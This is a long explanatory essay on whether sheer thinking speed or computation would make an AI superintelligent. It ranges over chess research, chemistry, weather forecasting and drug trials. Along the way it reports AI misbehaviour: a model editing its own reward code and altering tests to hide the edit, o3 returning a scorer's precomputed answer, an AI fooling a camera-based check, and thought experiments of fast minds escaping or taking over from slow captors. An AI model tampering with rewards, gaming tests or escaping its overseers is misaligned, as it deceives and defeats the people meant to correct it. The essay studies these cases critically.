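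Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should change people's minds about goal specification. It could judge ordinary situations about as sensibly as a person could, so programmers seemed to have a usable description of what people want. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a powerful AI to misunderstand human wishes, and that the problem was getting it to act on them. Barnett's argument about Soares's missing label is stronger, at least for everyday cases, but having the label doesn't by itself give an AI the goal.

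Researchers can also look inside these models to some extent. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared when the model read about the bridge in several languages or processed a picture of it. When researchers strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge constantly. The model is therefore less opaque than one of Soares's surviving programs, but a pattern that appears when somebody mentions a diamond isn't enough to show that a predicted future contains one.

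*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes this gap, again using a diamond. An AI guards the diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. They train the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases in which they know the answer. The AI may learn to report where the diamond is, or what a person watching the camera would believe. These two ways of answering give the same results throughout training and differ only when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

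Language models have also tampered with their scores in experiments. For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without that training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The result is evidence that milder forms of cheating can lead to reward tampering, but not that such tampering is common, because the rate was tiny and the set-up invited cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a more ordinary case in 2025. It had asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, but o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. When METR asked whether this was what the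 user wanted, o3 said no.

These failures may be manageable for a customer who just wants a lot of diamond. People already grow diamonds from carbon-containing gas, and a language model with access to factories could order more of the equipment while someone checks the stones. But Soares's goal was as much diamond as possible, which requires searching through every plan the computer can represent. If a language model ranked those plans, it would have to identify diamond correctly in descriptions unlike anything in its training, including any that would lead it to give the highest score to a plan that produces no diamond.

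## A dog's mind and a human mind run very fast

A computer does nothing until someone gives it a program, but a living mind already has one, along with memories, wants and habits of thought. Several writers have therefore asked what would happen if an existing mind ran faster. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind would ever produce a human insight if "a thousand years of doggy living" were squeezed into a short time.

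Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, clearly expected the answer to be no. He called a mind like ours that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than greater speed, though he found it hard to say what. He thought many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind when they should have considered the strong kind.

Even weak superhumanity worried Vinge. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited data access to captors who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape within a few years of her own time. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes 32 seconds outside, so a plan that took her ten years to work out would be ready in just over five minutes. However, if the captors took a minute to answer a question, she would wait nearly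 two years. She could use that time to prepare for every answer she could think of, but she couldn't make them answer sooner, and her plan would work only if there was a way out.

Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that a mind whose capacity never grows would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, or a day or so outside. These are guesses, since no mind has lived that long.

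The question about the dog also relies on intuition, since nobody has run the experiment. If Vinge is right, extra speed won't raise at least one kind of mind to the next level, but human minds may not have that limit. Finney thought they did, and argued in a 1996 debate that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought.

### Twenty poodles and a program

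In 1997 Bostrom asked the Extropians whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. His half-serious recipe for a genius dog went as follows:

1. Teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, which reads one symbol at a time from a tape and looks up in a fixed table what to do next. Coloured lights show the dogs the input, and they answer by pushing with a paw. Bostrom allowed a few months for this.
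2. Copy the dogs' brains into a simulation on a computer the size of Jupiter.
3. Show each simulated dog the tape by stimulating its optic nerves, and read its answer from its motor nerves. The tape also contains the instructions, so the dogs don't have to remember them.
4. Use the answer that most of the dogs give, and give a virtual electric shock to any dog that disagrees.
5. Have the machine run a "universal intelligence algorithm", or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

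Bostrom included the vote because dogs get bored and make mistakes, though he assumed they wouldn't all get bored at once. Suppose each dog has to choose between two answers and gets 5% of them wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least half of the twenty dogs are wrong on the same step is about one in 90 million. With sixty dogs, it is about one in 4 × 10^22. Enough dogs could therefore run very long programs reliably, provided their mistakes were independent.

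The dogs' cleverness makes no difference to the result. If the tape contains a tic-tac-toe program, the dogs play tic-tac-toe, and transistors running the same program would give the same answers. Yudkowsky made this objection the day Bostrom posted his recipe, arguing that whether the program is intelligent doesn't depend on who or what carries out its steps. He thought Bostrom had made much the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

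The disagreement was partly about words. Bostrom had already written that a sped-up person could be a superintelligence only "provided she run an appropriate program". He didn't have that program, but he guessed that it might be simple enough for a person to memorise, which was also his hope for the ordinary programmer with the genie's computer.

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, wrote that no amount of speeding up will make the brain of a dog that thinks its own thoughts equivalent to a human brain. This is consistent with his recipe, because the poodles produce works of genius only by following instructions from outside. He added that some people believed in a strong superintelligence that no human brain could match at any speed, but warned that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

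### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the weak and strong kinds with three forms.

| Form | Definition | Bostrom's illustration | Work it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does everything a human mind can do, but much faster | A copy of a human brain that writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon | Long series of steps that must follow one another |
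| Collective | Consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present system | A planet with a million times the Earth's population | Work that divides into parts |
| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind, and vastly smarter | A mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's | Problems that cannot be divided and may need new concepts |

The copied brain in the table runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. At that speed, a teacup dropped from a metre would seem to take 75 minutes to reach the floor. Such speeds may be physically possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times per second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row,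 a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and it assumes that people have found the right computation to run.

Bostrom gives two reasons to think that the quality of a mind depends on more than its speed. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, yet these animals have no complex language and make few tools, if any. And some people with otherwise normal minds have amusia and cannot recognise simple tunes, apparently because they lack a specialised circuit. There may also be circuits that no human has, and a mind with them might easily do things that are impossible for us.

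He also argues that the difference between the forms matters less in the long run. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group's opening post on the chapter, summarises his terms. A superintelligence's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do through other minds it creates. Any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to build the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

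Bostrom's claim about indirect reach is weaker than it may sound, because he says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if we can eventually build a superintelligence. The comparison leaves out how long the building takes, and a builder that needs a century may lose to one that needs a week. It also assumes that the builder has the necessary materials and equipment. The claim doesn't cover a fast dog, because Bostrom defines speed superintelligence by what a human mind can do.

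Grace suggested that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group. A mind running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group may have more varied knowledge and approaches, but she saw no reason why a single fast mind couldn't try different approaches one after another.

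Members of the reading group also doubted the value of sheer numbers. Bostrom estimated that his crowded planet would have 700,000 living scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre. One reader replied that the number of scientists had probably grown at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of recognised significant advances had hardly changed by his own counts. He blamed organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues discover. A graphene researcher thought the easy discoveries had run out, because each experiment he published left only harder ones to do. A single fast mind would avoid the organisational problem but still face a shortage of easy discoveries. The participants had no data to clearly separate the two explanations.

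### Whether quality is only speed

Another discussion in the reading group began with an argument about Turing machines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, and as far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can do everything computable. A person could therefore do whatever a quality superintelligence does, only much more slowly. If so, it was hard to see how a quality superintelligence differed from a speed superintelligence.

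According to one reply, a system that becomes 10% faster does every task about 10% faster, whereas a better method may make no difference to most tasks but suddenly make one of them feasible. Suppose a program has to divide a network so that the number of links it cuts is within 15% of the maximum. If its method only guarantees a result within 20%, running it faster doesn't improve the guarantee, and a program that needs certainty may have to use a very slow exact search. A method that guarantees 15% immediately makes the task quick.

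But a better method can also look like more speed. Another participant gave the example of a search algorithm that needs about n log n steps where an older one needed n². The newer algorithm takes about 100 times fewer steps for a list of 1,000 items, and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the computer had become faster or the searcher smarter. More speed can also make up for a poor method, as when a researcher runs more trials to get the same accuracy from a less efficient experimental design.

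The most direct answer to the original argument was that somebody has to work out an algorithm before a Turing machine can solve a real problem. The writer imagined that a Dark Lord gave him a ridiculously fast machine and that he passed it on to a monkey. The monkey would know it wanted unlimited bananas, but not how to use the machine to get them. He thought he would do better, since he could think of some interesting uses for it. But his ability to choose algorithms would still limit him, so the machine wouldn't easily let him change everything he wanted to in the world or find a really good strategy.

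Others doubted that people could imitate a Turing machine at all. One had done it for a class and thought that even a massive team would struggle, given how many errors people make in ordinary bookkeeping. Another replied that people could repeat and check steps until errors became rare, much as Bostrom's poodles do by voting. That makes the imitation possible in principle, but it doesn't answer the objection about the monkey. A patient person could follow some procedure for any solvable task, but might not be able to find it.

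With unlimited speed and a test for correct answers, a person could follow Levin's universal search and mechanically find a program that produces a correct answer. A finite speed-up helps much less. Each extra bit of program length doubles the search, so running a million times faster allows for a program about 20 bits longer, or two and a half characters of text. To find a much longer program, the person would need knowledge that narrows the search.

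### How far ahead people look

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people can't choose the best possible option, because they don't know every option, can't foresee every consequence and can't do all the calculations. Someone selling a house might therefore decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, a strategy Simon called satisficing. A very fast thinker could calculate the ideal price to hold out for, given the probability of each future offer, but would still have to estimate those probabilities.

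Psychologists have studied these limits mostly through chess. Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud, and one master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. In work published in 1946, de Groot found that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players but didn't search noticeably deeper. William Chase and Simon later showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. In positions from real games, a master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage largely disappeared, so he had probably been recognising familiar patterns in the real positions.

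Those results suggest that chess skill is mostly knowledge, but de Groot's positions may not have required much searching. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet (2004) used more complicated positions and found that skilled players searched more widely and more deeply.

Studies of fast chess also give mixed results. In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Bruce Burns (2004) found that blitz tournament results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. Mostly the same people therefore win at both speeds, but Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more and larger errors in rapid games than in slow ones. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) examined games on an internet server and in world championship matches, and found that ratings predicted the winner less well as time limits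 became tighter. This suggests that strong players rely on slow thinking at least as much as weak ones do.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tried to separate the sources of skill with a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so nobody can search it all. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It correctly predicted 40.8% of moves that the researchers had not used to fit it.

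The fitted model gave three measures for each player: how many moves ahead the player planned, how often the player overlooked a pattern, and how accurately the player judged the value of positions. The table shows how these changed with practice and with more time.

| What changed | Moves planned ahead | Patterns overlooked | Judgement of positions | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sessions of practice (30 people) | More | Fewer | Slightly worse | 90 Elo points higher |
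| First 100 games on a mobile app (1,000 people) | More | Fewer | Better | Higher |
| Limit of 20 seconds per move, compared with 5 (30 people) | More | More | No clear change | No clear change |

People gained 90 points over the five sessions, and the researchers attributed 36 of them to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Worse judgement took away about 7 points, and the three measures did not explain the rest. The app users' judgement improved, perhaps because it started out poorer than the laboratory players'.

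The bottom row is the most relevant to speed, because giving players four times as long to think is much like making them think four times faster. With more time, the players looked further ahead but didn't play detectably better. The researchers attribute this to people overlooking more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further. The experiment was small and the extra time modest, so it could have missed a slight improvement, and we can't use it to predict what a million-fold speed-up would do.

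In later practice sessions, players moved faster and still planned further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts see the important patterns more sharply and can therefore evaluate more positions per second. If so, some of the apparent gain in thinking speed comes from learning what to look at. The depth figures are estimates from the model, however, and the researchers couldn't rule out that people use patterns it doesn't include. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. The study's results suggest that recognising patterns makes searching more efficient. The researchers expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess or Go, where many important patterns are far from obvious.

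De Groot's master shows how little speed adds when the method stays the same. If he had considered a million times as many positions, he would have examined 44 million before choosing a move, which Deep Blue could do in less than a quarter of a second. He might well have judged each position better than Deep Blue did, but that advantage would have come from his knowledge of chess.

### What a fast person could do that a fast dog could not

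A person with a thousand years to get better at chess would probably find better methods than examining positions one by one. She could study old games, invent a notation for her ideas and eventually write a chess program. Claude Shannon described such a program without ever having played like a world champion, and the engineers who built Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, couldn't have beaten him themselves. People can therefore build things that surpass them, at least where they can test the result. Nobody has seen a dog write down a procedure, find a mistake in it and teach the corrected version to other dogs.

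This is a good reason to doubt that a fast human would be stuck as Vinge's dog is. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand, given enough time and memory. For example, someone with amusia who can't recognise a tune by ear could measure the pitch and length of each note, write the numbers down and compare them with those of known songs. At a thousand times normal speed, she might finish before other listeners had named the tune. This procedure would replace the missing talent, but she would first need to know that pitch and length are what make a tune recognisable.

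Finney's doubt about the average person concerns discoveries that nobody has explained yet. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone, before he announced a proof. If he had thought a million times faster, he would have needed less than four minutes. That tells us little about what an average person would achieve in seven thousand years, because we don't know how much of Wiles's success came from time and how much from seeing which ideas were worth pursuing.

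But the fast person doesn't have to make every discovery herself. If she can write one program that is better than she is at writing programs, it can continue the work, and this is how Bostrom expects speed to lead to quality. She may fail many times first, since failures take little outside time. However, she needs a way to recognise a better program and enough understanding to know what to try next. Bostrom's poodles lack both and depend on whoever writes the tape.

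She would also be only one person. At a million times normal speed, she would do a million years of thinking in one calendar year. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers in the world in 2018, who together did a million years of work in about six weeks. Her years would come one after another, so she could build each idea on the last without explaining it to anyone, which might make them worth far more than a million separate years. But the researchers have laboratories and patients. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that even a superintelligent drug developer would need these at first.

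## Chemistry, weather and medicine: calculation, measurement and experiment

A very fast drug developer would want to replace as much laboratory work as she could with calculation. She might try this in chemistry, because physicists have known Schrödinger's equation, which governs atoms and molecules, since 1926. But computational chemistry is still hard, even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used chemistry in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* as an example of how little raw computing power can achieve.

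### What a larger molecule costs

The difficulty arises because electrons affect one another. An exact calculation can't treat them one at a time, so it has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. If a program represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt then have 1,000^28, or 10^84, possible arrangements, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Each additional electron multiplies the number of arrangements by 1,000.

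Chemists therefore use approximations, which they compare by how fast the computing required grows with N, the size of the system. According to *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026), a paper on doing such calculations with neural networks, chemists often regard the CCSD(T) method as the "gold standard", but the computing it requires grows as N^7. A molecule twice as large takes 2^7 = 128 times as much computing, which limits routine use to small molecules.

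| How the cost grows | Cost of doubling the size | What a trillion times more computing allows |
|---|---|---|
| N² | 4 times as much | A system a million times larger |
| N³ | 8 times | 10,000 times larger |
| N⁴ | 16 times | 1,000 times larger |
| N⁷ | 128 times | About 52 times larger |
| Exact calculation on the grid above | 10^84 times, going from 28 electrons to 56 | Four more electrons |

Naam puts even the fastest and least accurate approximations in the top row.

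Better programs help, within limits. *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025) describes a version for graphics processors that should complete about 8,000 calculations of the forces between molecules in 70,000 node hours (a node is one computer in a cluster). An earlier project needed 1.5 million node hours. Because computing time grows as N^7, this 21-fold saving extends the method only to molecules about 55% larger. Reformulating the method so that computing time grows more slowly could achieve more, and one such version already works for systems of at least 50 atoms.

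A computational physicist has given a similar example from semiconductor research, the calculation of a material's band gap. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have, and it determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. Suppose a rough method takes one minute for 100 electrons and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. If N is the number of electrons, the rough method's running time grows as N³ and the accurate method's as N⁴, so for 10,000 electrons the rough method takes two years and the accurate one 19,000 years. The rough method often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, even the accurate one was off by 8% for diamond, which has a very simple structure. The physicist saw no reason to assume that a superintelligent AI would find a much better method, because mathematics limits the accuracy that any method can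 reach in a given time, and nobody knows where that limit lies.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replied to Naam that such arguments usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is hard in theory, but by 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Users can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way. Even a small improvement can be valuable, since a delivery company that removed the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over rivals with equally thin profit margins.

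How well this answers Naam depends on how much error the user can tolerate. A lorry still delivers every parcel if its route is 0.05% too long. Small errors matter more in drug design. Chemists call a calculated energy accurate if it is within about one kilocalorie per mole of the measured value, but at room temperature an error of that size changes the predicted strength of a drug's binding by a factor of about five.

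Naam extended his argument to machines that design better machines. If designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 41% more intelligent than itself, that successor could design one about 19% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2, so no successor would be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI. Gwern objected to an earlier version of this calculation because it held the amount of computing fixed. An AI that needed more computing for each improvement could try to obtain it, and even a limited improvement over human intelligence could have enormous consequences.

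The dispute about chemistry disappears with Finney's instantaneous machine, because its owner could solve Schrödinger's equation on as fine a grid as she liked, adding relativistic corrections for heavy atoms. But she would still have to specify which atoms were where. As the physicist pointed out, nobody can calculate the exact band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its impurities, temperature and pressure.

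### Two routes to the shape of a protein

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had remained hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and drug designers want to know that shape so they can look for molecules that fit it.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, tried to find such shapes by simulating the movement of every atom until the chain folded. Its engineers built Anton, a computer completed in 2008, with chips designed for this kind of calculation. Anton works out the forces on all the atoms, moves each atom slightly and repeats. One step covers about 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a millisecond takes about 400 billion steps. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues reported that 12 small proteins, each with 10 to 80 amino acids, had folded in Anton's simulations into the shapes that experimenters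 had measured. The researchers could also follow how each protein folded.

Anton's programs treat atoms roughly as charged balls joined by springs instead of solving Schrödinger's equation. Chemists adjust the charges and springs to match quantum calculations and laboratory measurements. In 2012 Alpan Raval and colleagues, also at D. E. Shaw Research, used long simulations to try to improve rough models of 24 proteins, but most of the models drifted away from the measured shape. The researchers compared these simulations with others that had started from the measured shape and concluded that the main problem was inaccurate forces, which a faster Anton would not have corrected.

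DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding process. DeepMind trained the neural network on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined and on large databases of amino-acid sequences. In a 2020 competition to predict structures that the organisers had not yet released, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. These predictions do not show how a protein folds, and they are less reliable for proteins that have no single fixed shape.

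Training AlphaFold took a few weeks on a moderate number of chips, but collecting the protein structures it was trained on had taken laboratories around the world half a century. The Protein Data Bank, which stores them, opened in 1971. Its managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing all 170,000 would cost about $17 billion.

Naam proved too pessimistic about predicting protein structure, but computing speed was only part of the reason. AlphaFold also depended on a new learning method and on experiments that other people had already done. Those experiments may not have been indispensable, because an instantaneous computer with exact physics might calculate the shape of a protein that folds unaided from its sequence alone. But on the computers people had, learning from measurements worked much better than calculating from physics.

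### When better measurements stop helping

Weather forecasters know the equations of air and water well, and they have observations from all over the world. Their difficulty is that small errors in those observations grow. In a simple model, the error doubles every two days. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(E/e) days.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches 32 times its initial size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, adding about 20 days. A faster computer wouldn't reduce the initial error, so it wouldn't extend the forecast if the old computer already solved the equations accurately.

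The two-day doubling time is only an illustration. The simple model's more serious fault is assuming that all errors grow at the same rate. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested this assumption with a conventional model that calculates the physics of the atmosphere. Selz and Craig started several forecasts from almost identical conditions and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. Reducing the initial differences to about a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty steadily lengthened the useful forecast, as the simple model predicts. Below that level, smaller differences grew faster, because tiny disturbances multiply quickly in storm clouds and then spread to larger weather systems. The useful forecast therefore levelled off at about 12 or 13 days by their chosen standard.

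For example, suppose halving the initial error adds two days to a forecast, halving it again adds one day, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Even an unlimited number of halvings would then add only four days in total. Under the simple model, a government with enough money could get a forecast of any length by improving its instruments, but no government could do so if Selz and Craig's physics-based model is right.

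### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Machine-learning forecasts have recently challenged this limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to predict the weather from decades of records. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran it from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with what had happened. They then worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the initial weather that would improve the forecast, and repeated this many times. These changes reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days.

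The researchers could make these adjustments only because they already knew the outcome. They say the result proves that a model can forecast a month ahead from some starting conditions, but they leave open whether anyone could identify those conditions in time for a real forecast. When they tried the adjusted starting conditions in another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement was much smaller, peaking at 21% on the fourth day. Many of the adjustments had therefore probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

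In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting weather fixed and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting weather did. A good fit to the outcome therefore can't show whether the original measurements or the model was wrong. When the researchers accepted only changes to the starting weather that helped both models, the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Such changes are more likely to correct real errors in the measurements.

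Such models may also be unable to reveal the true limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. None of the AI models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit, while others showed one that came from numerical noise. In some cases, this noise vanished when the researchers ran the same model on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models that forecast probabilities.

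Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this weakness helps explain why AI forecasts are so good. The training records leave out small, fast movements of the air, so the models learn the average effect of those movements without their rapidly growing errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps, which learned from finer detail, did so for only 2.0 days. In a simplified model of the atmosphere where the researchers could supply every detail, networks trained on all of it behaved more like the system itself but forecast its large-scale movements about seven times less accurately.

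A forecaster with an instantaneous computer would not have to choose between detail and accuracy. To estimate the chance of rain three weeks from now, she could simulate every starting state that fitted the observations and add up the probabilities of those that led to rain. This would give her the best estimate the observations allow, but if it came out at 50 percent, she still would not know whether it would rain.

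She might not need the forecast, since she could act to make it less important. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A farmer who can't predict hail can build a greenhouse, although that takes glass and labour.

### How much a little data can show

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate what a powerful mind could learn from a few observations. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the people of an Earth with an average IQ of 140 notice the stars flashing in a pattern, which turns out to be video. From a few frames, they work out that they live in a simulation and deduce the physics of the world outside. They have half a billion years for every three days that pass for the aliens running the simulation, and they use that time to take over. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence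 watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The computational physicist disagreed that three frames of a falling apple could reveal the laws of physics. A rough calculation supports the objection. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, but over that distance the increase moves the apple by less than the width of an atom. The difference between Newton's prediction and Einstein's is also smaller than an atom. One pixel might cover a millimetre, so the frames fit both theories and the much simpler theory that everything falls with the same constant acceleration.

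Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, and a machine that lists every short theory has it on the list before the camera is on. Watching the apple barely raises the theory's rank. Longer observation could raise it further, especially observation of things that the rival theories predict differently, such as the orbit of Mercury.

Weather forecasting provides better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past records alone would require about 10^30 years of data, but current AI models learned from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely matched today, whereas a neural network can combine what it learns from many days and places. An estimate of how much data a task needs may therefore depend more on the method it assumes than on the task.

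The physicist also conceded that an AI with internet access could look up the known laws of physics. Particular facts that nobody has written down are harder to get. Suppose an AI gets one guess at a man's password after chatting with him for a week. If the password is ten lower-case letters and digits, there are about 3.7 × 10^15 possibilities. The AI can do much better than chance by favouring common words in his language. But suppose the password is the name of his first cat, and a stranger named the cat before his parents adopted it. What he says may have no connection with the name, and if so, no amount of reasoning about the conversation will reveal it. The AI would have to ask him or find someone who remembers the cat.

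### Seventy-one patients and twelve weeks

Medicine needs many facts of this kind, and some don't exist until a patient has taken the drug. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says it made fewer than 80 molecules and took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to nominating a drug candidate, which is fast for the industry.

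Human testing began around the end of 2021, and the results of a trial in 71 patients in China appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The trial was also too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer, since many people with the disease survive for several years after diagnosis.

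If Insilico's computers had been infinitely fast, the design stage might have taken an afternoon, but the patients would still have had to take the drug for 12 weeks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a project can become at most 1/x times faster if a fraction x of its original time is spent on work that can't be sped up. For a drug that takes two years to design and eight to test, x is 0.8, so infinitely fast design would make the project only 1.25 times faster.

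### Thinking instead of experimenting

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the term "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems by thought alone. For example, he argued that no AI, however clever, could work out how to extend human life without experiments on living things, and cells and bodies take time to respond.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists five factors that could limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, restrictions that people impose, and the laws of physics. Unlimited computation would remove much of the problem of complexity, but the other four would remain. Amodei still expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, because he thinks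 intelligence can find ways around most of the obstacles over time. He offers this forecast as an informed guess, and his company sells AI.

His case rests partly on better thinking reducing the need for experiments. Amdahl's law takes the eight years of testing as fixed, but a better drug can shorten them. Statisticians often estimate the number of patients needed in each half of a trial as

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²,

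where δ is the average benefit that the trial should be able to detect and σ measures how much results vary between patients. If σ is 200 millilitres of breath and δ is 100, each group needs about 64 patients. If the drug works twice as well, 16 are enough, and doctors can recruit them sooner. Amodei makes a similar point, that trials are often slow because many drugs barely work.

Better predictions would also reduce the number of failed trials. About nine out of ten drugs that enter human testing never reach the market. If calculation raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, companies would test an average of two candidates for each success instead of ten.

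An instantaneous computer could also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing the most informative ones. Suppose its owner has a million models of a disease, all consistent with everything that doctors have published, and only one is right. If all of them predict that a certain drug will work, she doesn't need an experiment to choose between them. If they disagree, testing them one by one would take about 500,000 experiments on average. The computer could instead find an experiment for which half of the models predict one result and half the other, so that either result eliminates half a million. Twenty experiments that each halve the remaining models would leave only one. Kelly's critics are right that thought can replace many experiments, but if each experiment has only two possible results, no method can guarantee the answer in fewer than twenty.

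If she could plan all twenty in advance, and had enough laboratories and volunteers, she could run them at the same time and wait only for the slowest. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia ten years later could take ten years. She could finish sooner if an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, reliably predicted who would develop dementia. To find out whether it did, somebody would probably have had to take blood from healthy people and follow them for ten years.

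## A trillion times more training computation with the ideas of 2020

Forecasters have studied a more limited version of the question, in which the extra computation is finite and developers use it to train an AI. Training computation is the number of computing steps that go into fitting a model to data. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 steps to train. The forecasters asked how many steps developers would need to train an AI that changes the world with only the methods available in 2020.

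*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation. One estimate is the computation a person's brain does by the age of 30, which is about 10^24 operations if a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 per second. Another is 10^41 operations, for repeating the work of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution.

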